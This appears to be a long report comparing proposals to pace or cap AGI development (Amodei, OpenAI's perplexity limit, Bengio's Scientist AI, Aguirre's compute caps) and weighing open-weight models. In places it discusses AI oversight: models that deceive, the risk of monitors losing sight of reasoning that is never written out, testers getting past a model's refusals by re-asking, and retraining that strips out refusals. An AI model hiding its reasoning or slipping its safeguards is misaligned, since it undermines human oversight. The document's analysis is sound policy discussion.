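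In his essay, Dario Amodei proposes three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and a maximum pace, and their governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also backed the essay, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

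Amodei had not supported a slowdown earlier. In 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He thinks a pause then made little sense because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. Studying the risks in the models of that time, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them how such behaviour arises. He believes an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the danger.

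In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei turned these ideas into an outline for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists its main provisions:

- Companies would assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
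- Evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A company would wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. Suppose a company needs 180 days to build a model, and each model halves the time needed to build the next. The first five models take 180, 90, 45, 23 and 11 days, just under a year in total, and the sixth takes less than a week. If each model has to wait 90 days before it can help build its successor, the first five take nearly two years. After that, the company can complete at most about four rounds of self-improvement a year, however good its models become.

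The wait limits how often a company can take a step but not how large the step is. A company could also keep using its older models during the wait, so the real delay would be shorter than in the example. *Anthropic* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, reports that regulators could extend the wait and that Anthropic itself will try one of only 14 days. In the example, 14 days would still allow up to 26 rounds a year. Anthropic's other voluntary measure, delaying the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, is more substantial.

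Two critics doubt that these measures would bind anyone. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the proposals but thinks a company could write a reassuring risk report without changing what it does. He adds that evaluators have not yet received the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he called for it to slow down. Amodei's second essay partly answers Karpf by asking for laws. Until such laws exist, the companies decide for themselves how much access to give and how long to wait.

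### A limit relative to people

OpenAI published its own proposal, "People must remain in control of the future", on the same day. Amodei wants to control how fast AI improves, whereas OpenAI also wants to limit how capable it becomes. In the post, Altman and Brockman propose "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, one that pursues the goals its makers intended, if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

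Their other principle is that developers should pass each new capability threshold only after showing that they have sufficient safeguards. The test for the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. Developers now rely heavily on reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Brockman has warned that more advanced models may do more of their computation without writing it down, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. The article also reports that he and Altman oppose gradually handing control to AI.

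In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the plan a "high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) identifies three missing details: where the first limit lies, who would check that companies respect it, and what would happen to a company that did not. Without them, a company could endorse the proposal and carry on as before. However, OpenAI has suggested how to measure progress towards a limit.

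### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI's proposed measure is perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and it estimates how likely each possible token is to come next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives each token of a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

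*N* is the number of tokens, and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually appeared in position *i*.

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average is 1.39, and the exponential of that is 4, which is the perplexity. On average, the model is as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely tokens. A model that gave each token a probability of 0.5 would have a perplexity of 2, and one that gave each a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

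*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the company's scores as the logarithm of perplexity. If the logarithms are natural, as in the example, the scores correspond to the following values.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
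| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Important new results in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | About 50% | Not yet known |

Pachocki argues that major new abilities have mostly come from better prediction, so a lower prediction error is a warning that more are on the way. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring, such as a replacement for reading a model's written reasoning. He writes that AI could produce a rush of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and that safety research is unlikely to keep up.

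#### What the score says about danger

It is reasonable to test a model more thoroughly when its score falls, but the score doesn't predict what the tests will find. Pachocki concedes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and he does not know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. The score also doesn't measure a model's aims, its safeguards or the systems it can reach. Two copies of the same base model have the same perplexity even if one answers questions on an isolated computer and the other has the password to a power station's systems.

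Perplexity also misses much of what makes a model capable. It measures pretraining, and Pachocki acknowledges that letting a model reason step by step greatly improves its abilities without lowering the score. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, despite being released almost three years apart. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score in 2023 could therefore have allowed nearly all the progress of those years. A company nearing the limit could stop improving its pretraining and put more effort into later stages.

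Companies' perplexity scores are difficult to compare because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 0.25, while another splits the word in two and gives each half a probability of 0.5. Both give the whole word a probability of 0.25, but the first has a perplexity of 4 and the second a perplexity of 2. Evaluators could correct for this by averaging over characters instead of tokens, but they would still need to test every model on the same text and be sure that no company had trained on it. OpenAI's published scores come from its own internal code, which it is unlikely to give to competitors. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also considers different laboratories' scores not directly comparable.

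Perplexity fits OpenAI's own principle badly in one respect. Altman and Brockman want to limit AI relative to people, but perplexity compares models with one another, and no score corresponds to human intelligence. Regulators would have to use other tests to link scores to human abilities, which would bring back the disagreements over how to define AGI. OpenAI recommends using perplexity alongside other evaluations, so perplexity is more useful as one of several triggers for a safety review than as the limit itself.

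### A prohibition on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do so safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The introduction welcomes AI tools that could improve health and prosperity. The prohibition covers only systems that significantly outperform all people at essentially all cognitive tasks, so it would not apply to a system that only matched people.

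The conditions put the burden of proof on developers, since the prohibition stays in place unless they can convince other people. But the statement does not specify who would decide when scientists agree or how much public support is enough. Also, if AGI can help build superintelligence, a company may already have most of the necessary technology when it reaches the legal limit, and regulators would have little time to notice if it went past that limit.

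The institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults alongside the statement. In it, 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. The poll also found that 73% wanted robust regulation of advanced AI, and only 5% supported fast development without regulation.

Random error in a sample of this size is about two percentage points, too small to explain the majority among people who answered these questions. But the 64% includes both people who want proof of safety first and people who never want superhuman AI, and these groups would disagree about whether such proof should end a prohibition. Most respondents had probably thought little about superhuman AI, and they were not asked what benefits they would give up for safety. The poll is good evidence that Americans distrust an unregulated race, but weaker evidence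 that they would support a particular ban once they knew its drawbacks.

### AI without goals

Bengio, one of the researchers who developed deep learning, would restrict a different property, agency. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he co-wrote, argues that the danger comes from agents that pursue goals in the world, and that developers should build a non-agentic "Scientist AI" instead. This proposal is looser than the statement in that a Scientist AI could in principle understand the world better than any person, but stricter in that the paper also warns against general agents that are no more capable than people.

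A Scientist AI would have two parts. One would generate theories to explain the available data and estimate how likely each is to be true. The other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would have no lasting goals and as few ways as possible to act on the world. Bengio and his colleagues would train it to explain what it observes, not to please users or complete tasks, so its training would also differ from the kind Acemoglu criticises.

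They also suggest using it to check the actions of other AI systems. Suppose an agent asks to change the settings in a chemical plant. The Scientist AI considers one theory of how the plant works 70% likely, and under that theory the change has a 1% chance of causing harm. It considers a rival theory 30% likely, under which the chance is 40%. The overall probability of harm is

0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 40% = 12.7%.

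If the operators accept at most a 5% risk, the system blocks the change. A system that used only the likelier theory would have approved it. The check therefore depends on including unlikely theories, which is difficult when they concern an entire economy rather than one plant.

The Scientist AI proposal is a research programme with no regulator or legal limit, so companies and funders would decide whether to follow it. It leaves open the possibility of building powerful agents later, and its authors hope that a Scientist AI could help researchers find out whether that can be safe.

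### Closing the gates to AGI

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants the law to stop AGI itself. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he reads AGI as "autonomous general intelligence", a system that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent. He considers each property manageable separately. AlphaFold, for example, is highly intelligent at one task but does nothing on its own. He considers the combination dangerous because such a system could replace people across most activities and escape their control.

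Aguirre would regulate systems more strictly as they combine more of these properties. Simple tools would face few rules, while a system strong in all three would need government approval based on evidence that it was safe. He would also have governments cap the computing power behind any one model at 10²⁷ calculations for training and 10²⁰ a second for running it, until an international agreement raised those limits. He wants strict liability for systems that combine all three properties, so the developer would pay for any harm even if it had taken reasonable care. Zvi quotes Amodei as preferring liability based on fault, under which a careful developer would not have to pay.

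Regulators can measure computing power more easily than intelligence, because large training runs need many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. But a fixed cap on computing power becomes weaker as training methods improve, so regulators would have to keep lowering it. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, after five years a model at the cap could do what would once have taken 32 times the limit. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity and quoted by Zvi, considers perplexity a better basis for pacing AI development than computing power, because it would register some of the efficiency improvements that a compute cap misses.

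The strictest proposal comes from two American legislators, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who announced a bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban companies from developing or deploying superintelligence. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), their definition includes systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", so the ban would also cover AGI. Because the definition of AGI is disputed, a court might have to decide whether a model that solves research-level mathematics but forgets what it learned last week matches human performance.

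| Proposal | What developers may build | What they may not build | Who decides | What lifts the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Any model that passes safety checks | Unsafe models, or successors built with a new model during its wait | Government, informed by independent evaluators | Passing the checks and completing the wait |
| OpenAI | Models below the agreed threshold | Models above it that lack safeguards | Developers agree standards, and society decides the final limit | Proof of safeguards, starting with monitoring |
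| Statement on Superintelligence | AI tools and human-level AI | Superintelligence | Nobody named | Scientific consensus and public support |
| Bengio and colleagues | AI that explains and predicts | General agents that nobody can show to be safe | Developers and funders | Evidence that agents can be safe |
| Aguirre | Tools, and approved systems below the caps | Models above the compute caps | National regulators, then an international agreement | Agreement to raise the caps |
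| Sanders and Casar | AI below human level | AI that matches or exceeds people | US Congress | Only a new law |

### The pull towards agents

Bengio's proposal, and to a lesser extent Aguirre's, depends on people being content with tools. The writer Gwern Branwen disputed that assumption in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that agents are more useful because they can act without waiting for a person, which matters in fast work such as trading, and because they can learn better. In his view, a system that chooses which data to examine, which experiments to run and how long to think will improve faster than one that only receives examples.

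Keeping a person involved can take more time than people expect. If an agent takes 600 steps to do a job and someone spends 30 seconds approving each one, the approvals take five hours. Reviewing only the riskiest 2% of steps takes six minutes, and competition will push companies to review even fewer. Users can also turn a tool into an agent by asking it which action would best achieve a goal, carrying out that action, and asking again.

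Events have largely supported Branwen. Developers now sell agents that write software and run other programs. Amodei's "virtual biologist", which would run its own experiments, would also be an agent. A Scientist AI could suggest the same experiments, but people would have to choose and run them, so progress would probably be slower.

This objection is strong against relying on developers to prefer tools voluntarily, but much weaker against a law. Branwen explains why companies will choose agents when they are free to, and governments regulate many products because the dangerous version is cheaper or more useful. Aguirre's strict liability would make agents more expensive, reducing their advantage. Bengio's system could also make agents safer by checking what they do, even if they became widespread.

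### Rivals who refuse

Limits may also fail because some developers or countries ignore them. Governments responded badly to Amodei's first essay. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Relations between the two countries have since improved a little, and Amodei welcomed their agreement to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, though this is still far from an agreement on limits.

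Amodei uses the same objection against proposals stricter than his own. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Zvi replies that America's lead over China is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. Competition from rivals is a reason to reject a pause only if some of them would not join it.

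In the rivalry game, an agreement was worth keeping once inspectors had a better than 43% chance of catching a cheat early. By that standard, some limits are much easier to enforce than others. Inspectors could check Aguirre's caps by looking for the chips and electricity that a very large training run requires. To check a perplexity score, they would need access to the model and a secret test text. To enforce Amodei's waiting period, they would have to know what a company's employees and agents were using a new model for each day. Evaluators inside the company might manage that, but a rival state is unlikely to admit American evaluators to its laboratories. Bengio's approach may be hardest to verify, because inspectors would have to establish that a system had no goals.

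A national law can at least bind companies within one country. The Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would let the US commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", WLRN reports. Such a law would help careful developers who fear losing ground to American competitors. It would not directly affect China, but it could still delay superintelligence because the companies closest to building it are mostly American.

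### Benefits forgone

Every limit does harm if AGI would have cured diseases sooner. Amodei feels this personally because his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. In Bostrom's analysis of delay, waiting can still save lives on balance if it reduces the risk from AGI quickly enough. The case for a limit therefore depends on how much each month of delay improves safety, and on what AI people can still use in the meantime.

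By this test, Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days would lose little. Each later model would arrive somewhat later, but patients and scientists could presumably still use the new model, because the wait restricts only its use in building a successor. The loss from OpenAI's limits might be small or large, depending on where the first limit lies, which OpenAI has not said. Bengio and Aguirre would keep specialised medical tools, so the loss under their proposals depends on how many discoveries need a general agent, which is still unclear.

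A permanent ban is harder to defend on these grounds. It would give up whatever benefits only AGI can bring, even if researchers later found a way to make it safe. Casar accepts that loss because he thinks society should not permit AI "too powerful for humans to control", as he put it in a post quoted by Common Dreams. But that objection applies only to AI that humans can't control, and a system that met the bill's definition of superintelligence might one day be controllable. The Statement on Superintelligence allows for that possibility, whereas Congress would have to change the law to lift the bill's ban.

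Supporters of a slower pace also have to show that researchers will use the time well. Pachocki's forecast makes this urgent, because if AI speeds up pretraining more than safety research, each month without a limit widens the gap between them. A limit on using AI for pretraining research, but not for safety research, would slow pretraining without slowing safety work. Amodei's waiting period comes closest to this, provided that regulators can tell the two kinds of research apart. That may be difficult, because a method that makes a model more reliable often makes it more capable too.

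## The case for open models as a route to progress

Most proposals for limiting AGI assume that the developer keeps control of its model after release. OpenAI can monitor GPT-6.2 Astra or withdraw it, because customers reach the model through OpenAI's service. Other developers publish their models for anyone to download, and so permanently give up that control. They argue that AI improves faster this way, because thousands of people outside the company can work on the models.

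### Open weights and open source

A trained model consists mostly of its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and change an open-weight model, but its developer may keep the training data and code secret.

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, set stricter requirements for AI in October 2024. *The Open Source AI Definition* requires developers to release a model's weights along with the code and "data information" behind them. This information must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system". The Decoder reported that Meta's Llama models did not meet that standard. The Initiative also expects developers to publish all the training data they can legally share, but a model trained on confidential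 medical records could still qualify if its developer described the records well enough.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released the weights in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Olmo 3 is an open-source model from the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit in Seattle. The institute published the weights in November 2025, along with the training data, the code and copies of the model saved at different stages of training.

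A model's licence also affects whether it counts as open source. Meta lets anyone download Muse Spark Open, but a business with more than $20 million in yearly revenue needs a separate agreement before it sells access to the model, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. The Chinese developer DeepSeek sets no such limit. Open-source licences let people use a system for any purpose, so Meta's clause would disqualify Muse Spark Open even if Meta published all its data.

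### How openness is supposed to speed progress

Open models let outsiders check what developers and other researchers claim. In 2025 many researchers reported that small models became much better at mathematics when training rewarded them for correct answers. Rulin Shao and colleagues tested this in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) by giving out the rewards at random. A mathematics model from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family still improved by about 21 percentage points on a standard test, compared with 29 points when the rewards were accurate. Some other families gained little or nothing from random rewards. Much of Qwen's improvement therefore came from abilities it already had, which the training brought out. Shao's team could discover this only because several developers had published their models' weights.

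Adapting a model is also far cheaper than training one. A common method, low-rank adaptation, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. Suppose one layer of a model is a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, almost 16.8 million in all. The method trains two thin grids, one of 4,096 by 8 and one of 8 by 4,096, and adds their product to the original. Together the thin grids contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as the full layer. A hospital could use this method to teach a model the layout of its records without sending patients' data to another company.

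Developers can build on one another's published ideas. In April 2024 Meta's researchers proposed training language models to predict several words ahead instead of one. Meta's *Releasing New AI Research Models to Accelerate Innovation at Scale* (2024) announced models trained this way and released under a non-commercial licence. DeepSeek could still use a version of the idea in its V3 model that December, because it needed only the paper.

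Openness can push prices down. Any company with enough chips can rent out an open-weight model if the licence allows it, so hosts have to compete on price. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, found that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 on security tasks that both solved every time. Openness explains only part of that difference, since V4-Pro came out five months later and may be cheaper to run. Open developers also compete with each other. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* reports that DeepSeek and its rival MiniMax cut their prices the same week that Nvidia and the start-up Reflection released open models for businesses.

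These benefits require different kinds of openness, and many releases provide only some of them.

| What outsiders want to do | What the developer has to publish |
|---|---|
| Reuse an idea | A detailed paper |
| Study or adapt the model | Weights |
| Sell cheaper access | Weights, with a licence that allows it |
| Reproduce the training | Paper, code and data |

### DeepSeek R1 and its successors

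In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasoned at length before it answered. OpenAI hid most of that reasoning from users and did not publish the training method. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with similar abilities, and a paper explaining how to train one.

DeepSeek started from V3 and gave it problems, mainly in mathematics and programming, whose answers a computer could check. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem, and a simple program rewarded the correct ones. Training then made the model more likely to produce answers that beat the average of their group. Researchers call an answer's score its advantage. If *r*ᵢ is the reward for answer *i*, the advantage is

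*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose the model writes four answers, and the correct one earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Many earlier methods trained a second large model to estimate the expected reward. DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), uses the group's average instead, which saves a lot of computing power.

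With this training alone, an experimental version called R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 71% on AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American school students. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. DeepSeek therefore added a few thousand worked examples at the start of R1's training and more training at the end. It published the weights of both models but not the training data or code.

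Within days, a group at Berkeley led by Jiayi Pan reproduced the basic effect in a small model that played a number game, using less than $30 of computing power. Hugging Face started Open R1, a project to rebuild the missing data and code in public.

Reproducing R1's results at a larger scale was harder. When researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied GRPO to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, it scored only 30% on AIME, although DeepSeek had reported 47% for a similar experiment. In *DAPO* (2025), they complained that DeepSeek had left out important details, and they published their own, along with their code and data. One difficulty was that the model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong, because all the advantages are zero. Their version discards those groups and samples more problems. With this and three other changes, the model reached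 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used.

Other developers later adopted GRPO. Alibaba used it to train Qwen3 in 2025, and the French company Mistral used a modified version for its first reasoning model, Magistral. The Allen Institute combined GRPO with improvements from *DAPO* for Olmo 3.

This is good evidence that published methods spread quickly and that outsiders improve them. It is less clear how much time R1 saved. OpenAI had already shown that such models were possible, the Allen Institute had described training with checkable answers in November 2024, and Moonshot published a similar method on the same day as DeepSeek. Other researchers would probably have developed a similar method within months.

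R1's commercial importance is also disputed. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *Open-weight models*, describes R1 as rivalling OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They think this changed in 2026 with GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, which can do much of the coding work that drove Anthropic's revenue growth. If they are right, R1's published method mattered more than its use as a product.

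### What the advocates want

Mark Zuckerberg made the best-known business case in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an essay he published in July 2024 when Meta released Llama 3.1. He compared AI with operating systems. Large companies once sold their own closed versions of Unix, but Linux, which anyone could modify, eventually overtook them. Zuckerberg expected AI to develop in the same way, because developers want to adapt their models, protect their data and avoid depending on one supplier. He also acknowledged that openness served Meta's own interest, because the company did not make its money by selling access to models and did not want to depend on a competitor's AI as it had depended on Apple's phones.

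Improvements to open language models are harder to combine than improvements to Linux, which weakens the comparison between the two. A programmer who fixes a fault in Linux can send the fix back, and the next version will include it for everybody. Someone who adapts a language model ends up with a separate copy, and nobody has a reliable way to merge thousands of these copies into one better model. Developers share improvements mostly through papers, data and code, which a company can withhold even when it publishes weights.

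DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave a different reason in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. He thought secrecy would protect the company from competitors only temporarily, and that its lasting advantage was what its staff learned by working together. He also believed that DeepSeek lost little by publishing and that talented researchers like to see other people build on their work.

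Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo at the Allen Institute, argued for open models on grounds of national interest. He started the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models) in August 2025. He warned that researchers increasingly built on Chinese models because American companies offered too few good ones, and he called for American laboratories with more than 10,000 advanced chips to train open models. Several American companies, including Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, released large open-weight models in 2026, though they had their own commercial reasons.

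These arguments are about how to share AI, and people who accept them disagree about whether to pursue AGI. Liang told 36Kr that DeepSeek's goal was AGI, and Zuckerberg wants to give everyone superintelligence. Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh, who co-wrote the 2025 paper against AGI as a goal, worked at Hugging Face, which depends on open models. That same year, they and two colleagues argued that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. Organisations that keep their models closed also differ on AGI. OpenAI pursues it while keeping its best models closed, but a bank that builds a secret fraud detector does not.

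Open models particularly appeal to people who want the field to pursue many specific goals, because a small team can adapt one to its own problem without paying for the original training. But a company trying to build AGI can download the same model and read the same papers.

### How far open models trail

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which no closed model had been clearly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. This test is generous to open models, because Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of its data and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of those recalculations. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months. The difference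 in scores between open and closed models was about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

AISI found that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months in cybersecurity. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it only matched a model nearly seven months older. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that open-weight models can look strong but sometimes generalise less well. Anthropic competes with these models, and AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. The pattern is still worth watching because long tasks are closer to how people use agents.

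Later measurements vary.

| Who measured, and when | What they measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability since 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
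| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open-weight model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open-weight model | 177 days |

The last two figures, from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), show why the date of measurement matters. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model arrives. If developers released a new leading open model every 100 days, each 64 days behind at release, the lag would range from 64 to 164 days and average 114. Figures from the day of release therefore understate how far behind open models usually are.

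Public benchmarks may also overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public and private tests and concludes that the public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Epoch suspects that open developers tune their models more aggressively to public tests. It adds that closed developers do not always release their best models, which would make the true gap even larger.

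The lag has not shrunk steadily. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months in cybersecurity for most of 2025, so its 2026 result was an improvement. But Epoch's October figure was at the upper end of AISI's new range. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* predicts that Chinese models, which include most of the leading open ones, will fall up to nine months behind. American officials have tightened the rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia, and American developers have made their models harder to copy.

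### Whether open models lead or follow

A model that trails on benchmarks can still introduce a valuable method, as DeepSeek's did. Closed developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic can read open developers' papers while keeping some of their own research private. Some of the progress in closed models therefore probably comes from open research, though outsiders can't tell how much.

Open developers also depend on closed models, partly through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. One example is Meta's Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a personal computer. According to Mynavi News' *Meta、PCで動く300億パラメータAI「Muse Glimmer」公開 AIモデルのオープン化を再加速* (2026), Meta distilled it from the larger Muse Spark, whose weights were private at the time. Glimmer made some of Spark's ability available to people who could not run a large model, but Meta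 had to build Spark first.

Meta was copying its own model. Senior American officials say they have evidence that Moonshot secretly trained on the outputs of American rivals, according to The American Conservative's *Zuckerberg Unveils AI Manifesto, Calls for Openness, Swipes at Rivals*. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress.

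Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October 2026, and developers increasingly hide their models' reasoning. These restrictions may help to show how much open models depend on copying closed ones. Open models should fall further behind if they mostly copy, but the lag should change little if their developers mostly rely on their own methods. The result will be hard to interpret, however, because the chip restrictions tightened at about the same time.

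The evidence so far suggests that open developers contribute methods to the frontier, but their models trail it in overall ability. This is enough to support openness as a way to spread and improve AI. But nobody has seen how fast open models would improve without closed ones to learn from, so the evidence does not support the stronger claim that open development could replace closed development without slowing progress.

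### Who pays for a free model

Training a leading model is extremely expensive, and a developer that gives the model away has to recover the money elsewhere. Meta sells advertising. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, so it benefits when more people use them. Moonshot and Z.ai sell access to their own models, even though other companies can host them. The Allen Institute depends on donations and grants, including $152 million that Nvidia and the US National Science Foundation committed in 2025.

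A company can change its policy on open models when its interests change, and Meta has done so more than once. It built its reputation in AI on the open-weight Llama models. In July 2025, as Meta reorganised its AI work around superintelligence, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released openly. In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model.

Meta then moved back towards open models. It released the small Muse Glimmer in August under a permissive licence, and Zuckerberg promised to publish the weights of its larger model, as Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model* reports. He argued that a few companies or institutions should not control superintelligence, and asked the US government to ease restrictions on training data that he said put American open models at a disadvantage. Meta released the open-weight version of Muse Spark on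 15 October, with the $20 million clause in its licence, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*.

Developers who had built products on Llama could keep using the versions they had downloaded, an advantage over a closed service that the provider can alter or shut down. But they could not count on Meta to publish a better version. Price competition helps users but makes this problem worse, because the company that makes a model earns less from it when other companies host it cheaply. One response is Meta's revenue clause, which gives students and small firms the model free but requires large hosts to negotiate. The clause may help pay for the next model, but it also weakens the competition that was supposed to lower prices.

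Governments that wanted open models for research could depend more on public funding than on a company's goodwill. This is the best reason to support Lambert's proposal for well-equipped open laboratories, although a government would still have to decide whether the results were safe to publish.

### The misuse objection

The strongest objection to openness is that nobody can recall a published model. A closed developer can watch for suspicious requests, block them, ban users and repair its safeguards when someone finds a way round them. AISI points out that the developer loses these options once the weights are public, because people can copy the model and run it on private computers.

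Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not solve the problem, because users can change the weights that refusals depend on, often removing the refusals with a short round of further training. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals of cybersecurity tasks without any retraining, by asking again a few times. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training for this reason, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026), and says the model met its criteria for release. Such training may deter casual misuse but is unlikely to stop someone who knows how to retrain a model.

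In an influential reply, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, meaning how much danger they add to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. Showing that a criminal could misuse an open model is not enough to establish that risk. For example, a model that repeats instructions from a public library adds little danger.

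They proposed six steps for assessing each kind of misuse:

- identify the threat
- estimate the risk that exists without open models
- examine the defences that already exist
- look for evidence that open models add to the risk
- consider how easily people can defend against the addition
- state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions

Most of the studies they reviewed had skipped some of these steps, so the evidence was too thin to show how much danger open models added. They judged the marginal risk low for finding software vulnerabilities automatically, partly because defenders could use the same tools. They judged it substantial for sexual images of people made without their consent, since open image models had made such pictures much easier to produce.

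#### What newer models change

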